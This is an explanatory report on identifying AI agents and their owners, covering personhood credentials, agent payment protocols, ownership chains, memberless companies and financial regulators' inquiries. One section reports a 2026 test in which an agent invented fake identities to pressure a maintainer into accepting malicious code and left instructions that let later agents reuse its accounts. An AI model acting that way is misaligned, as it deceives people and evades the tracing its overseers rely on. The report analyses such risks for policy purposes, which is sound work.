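The signature would still help the hosting company if Alder refused to pay. Under American agency law, a person can be responsible for acts that an outsider would reasonably think they had authorised, but it is uncertain how courts will apply this to AI agents. With a signed token, the company would have less need to argue about what it could reasonably have thought. Authenticated delegation therefore protects better against a customer who disowns an order than against a stand-in who accepts responsibility for it.

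### Proof that a person exists

A personhood credential shows that a real person is behind an account without revealing who it is. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which a government or another trusted organisation can issue the credential. The issuer checks that the applicant is a real person, for example from a passport or tax number, and has not already received one of its credentials.

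When a website asks, the holder's device produces a mathematical proof that the holder has a valid credential and, if necessary, has not used it on that site before. The website receives a pseudonym that works only there. Even if the issuer and several websites pooled their records, they could not use the credential to link the person's accounts.

A website can suspend someone who breaks its rules, and that person cannot return with the same credential. Other websites do not find out about the suspension. Credentials also expire or require a fresh check periodically, which makes them harder to sell or steal. Because short-lived credentials rarely need to be cancelled, the issuer can store less information about their holders.

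An agent could use its owner's personhood credential to show that a real person is behind it. If the owner did nothing about harm the agent caused on a website, the website could stop the owner from vouching for agents there. But Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a victim needs to know whom to sue, and the credential alone does not reveal that.

The credential is most useful against large numbers of accounts. Suppose an AI company accepts credentials from five issuers and allows one account for each credential. One person could open five accounts, so opening 24,000, the number of fraudulent accounts Anthropic reported, would take at least 4,800 people. The limit wouldn't stop Marta, who needs only one account, which Paul can open for her. If a website sets no limit, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear, where people verify accounts and hand them over to AI systems.

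The design assumes that an AI system can neither pass for a human in person nor break the cryptography. But an AI system that could hire someone to attend in person would not need to pass for a human itself. Issuers would have to replace the cryptography if someone found a weakness in it, and would probably have to reissue the credentials.

### Payment protocols for agents

Companies that handle payments need to know whether an agent is allowed to spend a particular sum. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes three commercial protocols for agents that shop.

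Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of the transaction. If someone changed the order afterwards, the mandate would no longer match it. The protocol also returns receipts. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates the agent to the merchant, which is separate from confirming that the shopper approved the order. A third protocol, from OpenAI and Stripe, standardises the checkout.

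Withdrawing permission is little use once a payment has gone through, so checks have to happen beforehand. *Provable Authority* summarises a proposal by Lan and colleagues for an addition to Google's protocol that makes each mandate usable only once, even if someone submits several copies at the same moment.

*Provable Authority* proposes a protocol that looks up an AI agent in the same record a company uses to set out what its human staff may sign for. Before each transaction, the protocol checks that the agent's permission is still current, reserves the amount against the agent's limits, and then issues a credential for that transaction only.

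The order of these steps matters when several agents share a budget. Suppose Alder allows its agents to spend £1,000 in total, and two of them each try to place an £800 order at the same time. If each checks the balance separately, both find £1,000 available and together they spend £1,600. If the system sets aside £800 for the first order, only £200 remains and the second order fails.

These checks protect Alder against an agent that overspends and the hosting company against an order Alder never approved. But they do not protect anyone against Alder's hidden owner, because Marta wants the order to go through and the company's records give Paul the authority to approve it.

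### The chain from Marta to the sub-agent

To trace the order back to Marta, an investigator would have to get four links right. Each of them has a different weakness.

| Link | Possible evidence | How Marta could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Marta to Alder | Ownership register, company papers, payments | Name Paul as the owner |
| Alder to the AI account | The AI company's business checks | Use an account that another company has lent her |
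| Account to agent | Agent ID, delegation token | Run the agent on her own computer |
| Agent to sub-agent | Link between the two IDs | Start the second agent by hand |

If each link is right 95% of the time and errors occur independently, the whole chain is right 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time. Nearly one order in five would lead to the wrong person or to nobody. For the chain to be right 95% of the time, each link would have to be right 98.7% of the time. Three more layers of sub-agents with the same error rate would lower the chain's accuracy from 81% to about 70%.

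Errors may not be independent. If they all occurred in the same badly kept accounts, the four-link chain could be right up to 95% of the time. If no two errors affected the same order, it would be right 80% of the time, so 81% is close to the worst case for accidental errors.

Marta can choose which link to attack, so the errors she causes are not accidental. Suppose three links in the chain are each right 99.9% of the time, but the company register lists the true owner in only 80% of cases where someone is trying to hide. The whole chain then works in 79.8% of those cases. Making those three links perfect would raise this to only 80%. Better credentials for agents would do almost nothing to stop Marta if she could still buy a company registered to a false owner.

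Even if every signature in her order for the server were genuine and every agent carried a valid ID, tracing the order would still lead no further than Paul.

### Companies with no human members

If software controlled a company that no human owned, there might be no person to identify. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that American law already made such companies possible. A founder forms an LLC, writes an operating agreement that commits it to following a program's decisions, and then resigns as its only member. Under a model law that several states have adopted, an LLC without members normally dissolves after 90 days. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. Two LLCs could also own each other, like the circles of companies on the UK register.

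Other scholars disagreed about whether this would work. Lynn LoPucki, also a law professor, accepted the argument in 2018 and warned that such companies would suit criminals. He doubted that states would close the gap, because they compete to attract companies. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, replied that LLC law does not give software an indirect route to legal personality.

The dispute is still largely theoretical. Open Ownership's *Predictions and facts*, which advises governments that run ownership registers, reports no known case in which an AI has owned and controlled a company without human involvement. Some American states have passed bills to stop AI from acquiring legal personality, while Wyoming recognises organisations that may be "algorithmically managed".

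A company without human members would have no human owner to name, and the senior manager whom FATF would have it record instead would be a program. Most legal definitions of beneficial ownership also include control, and Open Ownership points out that greater use of AI in running companies could therefore change which humans a company has to report. Open Ownership suggests requiring directors and beneficial owners to be verified humans.

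This would stop a company from presenting software as its owner, but a program that controlled the company's bank account could still pay someone to pose as the owner. A person who wants to hide has little reason to take the legal risk of using a memberless company, because an ordinary American LLC no longer has to report its owner to the federal government and a director is cheap to hire.

### Accounts that agents open themselves

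Agents can also acquire identities without forming a company. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute describes a July 2026 hacking test in which an agent invented several online identities and used them to press a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The testers had given it internet access and turned off the developer's misuse filters, so the test does not show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

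One agent in the test also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This is a problem for a scheme based on parent links, because the first agent had not started the later ones. A check when an account opens would not have revealed the change of user either. A website would have to check who is using an account each time it matters, or notice a change in the account's behaviour.

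Many of the usual checks on opening an account no longer work well against AI. Adler and colleagues noted in 2024 that AI systems could solve the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and could produce a convincing photograph of a person holding an identity document. Virtual telephone numbers and payment cards are also easy to get. A personhood credential would be harder for an agent to fake, but the agent could still use one lent by a human.

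### Regulators' questions about agents in finance

On 3 December 2026 the New York State Department of Financial Services asked banks, financial technology companies and AI developers how they use and supervise agents that deal with consumers. The inquiry concerns systems that take instructions from consumers and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no further human involvement (Faridi, 2026, *NYDFS Requests Information On Agentic AI Oversight In Banks*).

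The department already knows of consumers who use agents to compare prices, make purchases, cancel subscriptions and manage their money, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026). Its questions fall into four areas:

- uses, benefits and risks;
- data use and training;
- agents' actions and the controls on them;
- cybersecurity risks.

The inquiry does not treat identity as a separate area, but a bank could hardly describe its controls without explaining how it knows whose agent it is dealing with. The inquiry imposes no identity rule yet, though the answers will inform future policy. The department's acting head, Kaitlin Asrow, had already said in June that the regulator wanted to keep long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*).

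Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has been more explicit about identity. *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the regulator's planned framework will cover agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

Who bears the loss from a mistaken payment may affect identity checks as much as a direct rule would, because a bank that can pass the loss to its customer has less reason to spend money on checking agents. *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks' policies on liability for agents are unfair.

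### Anonymity, fraud and exclusion

The main argument for identifying agents is that they make it cheaper for one person to pose as many users, and harder for others to notice. People could already do this before capable agents existed. Adler and colleagues cite a 2017 public consultation on American internet regulation that received nearly 18 million comments from bots. If each person could have only a few accounts, an abusive user could not keep coming back under new names.

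A scheme that identifies every agent could also reveal a lot about the agents' users. In South and colleagues' design, the login provider could see which services a person's agents visited and build a profile of that person. Chan and colleagues worry that hackers could steal a deployer's list of users, or that a government could demand it. Someone who consults an agent about an illness or a political campaign has good reason to want privacy, even if they have nothing illegal to hide.

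Identity requirements also shut people out. Around 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, so a credential based on passports would exclude them at first. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics. People who run their own agents might have to switch to a large AI company just to get an ID that other businesses accept.

Even a voluntary credential would put pressure on people to verify their agents. Adler and colleagues argue that people with trustworthy agents will choose to verify them, so an unverified agent will look suspicious. That is useful against fraud, but a refugee without papers or a whistleblower who wants no record would look the same as a fraudster.

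The hardest choice is whether anyone should be able to uncover a user's name later. Chan and colleagues suggest that an ID could contain a user's identity but show it only to the authorities. Adler and colleagues instead want a credential that nobody can trace, even if the issuer and the websites work together. *Personhood credentials* also warns that a government might compel websites to hand over their records, so the design tries to leave nothing in them that would identify the user.

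The better choice depends on what the agent is doing. On a discussion forum, an untraceable credential can limit the number of accounts without revealing who holds which opinions. When an agent rents a server or moves a large sum, a victim may need to find the person responsible, and the customer gives up less privacy by being identified because the seller usually has their payment details already. Chan and colleagues likewise think that IDs are most justified for large financial transactions and for services that let agents contact people.

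*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) still lists when an agent's ID should link to its user as a research question. It also raises the question of how agent IDs could avoid the known problems with certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites. An agent ID scheme would depend on similar organisations. A careless or dishonest organisation could issue valid credentials to the wrong people, as an authorised agent can when verifying company directors in Britain.
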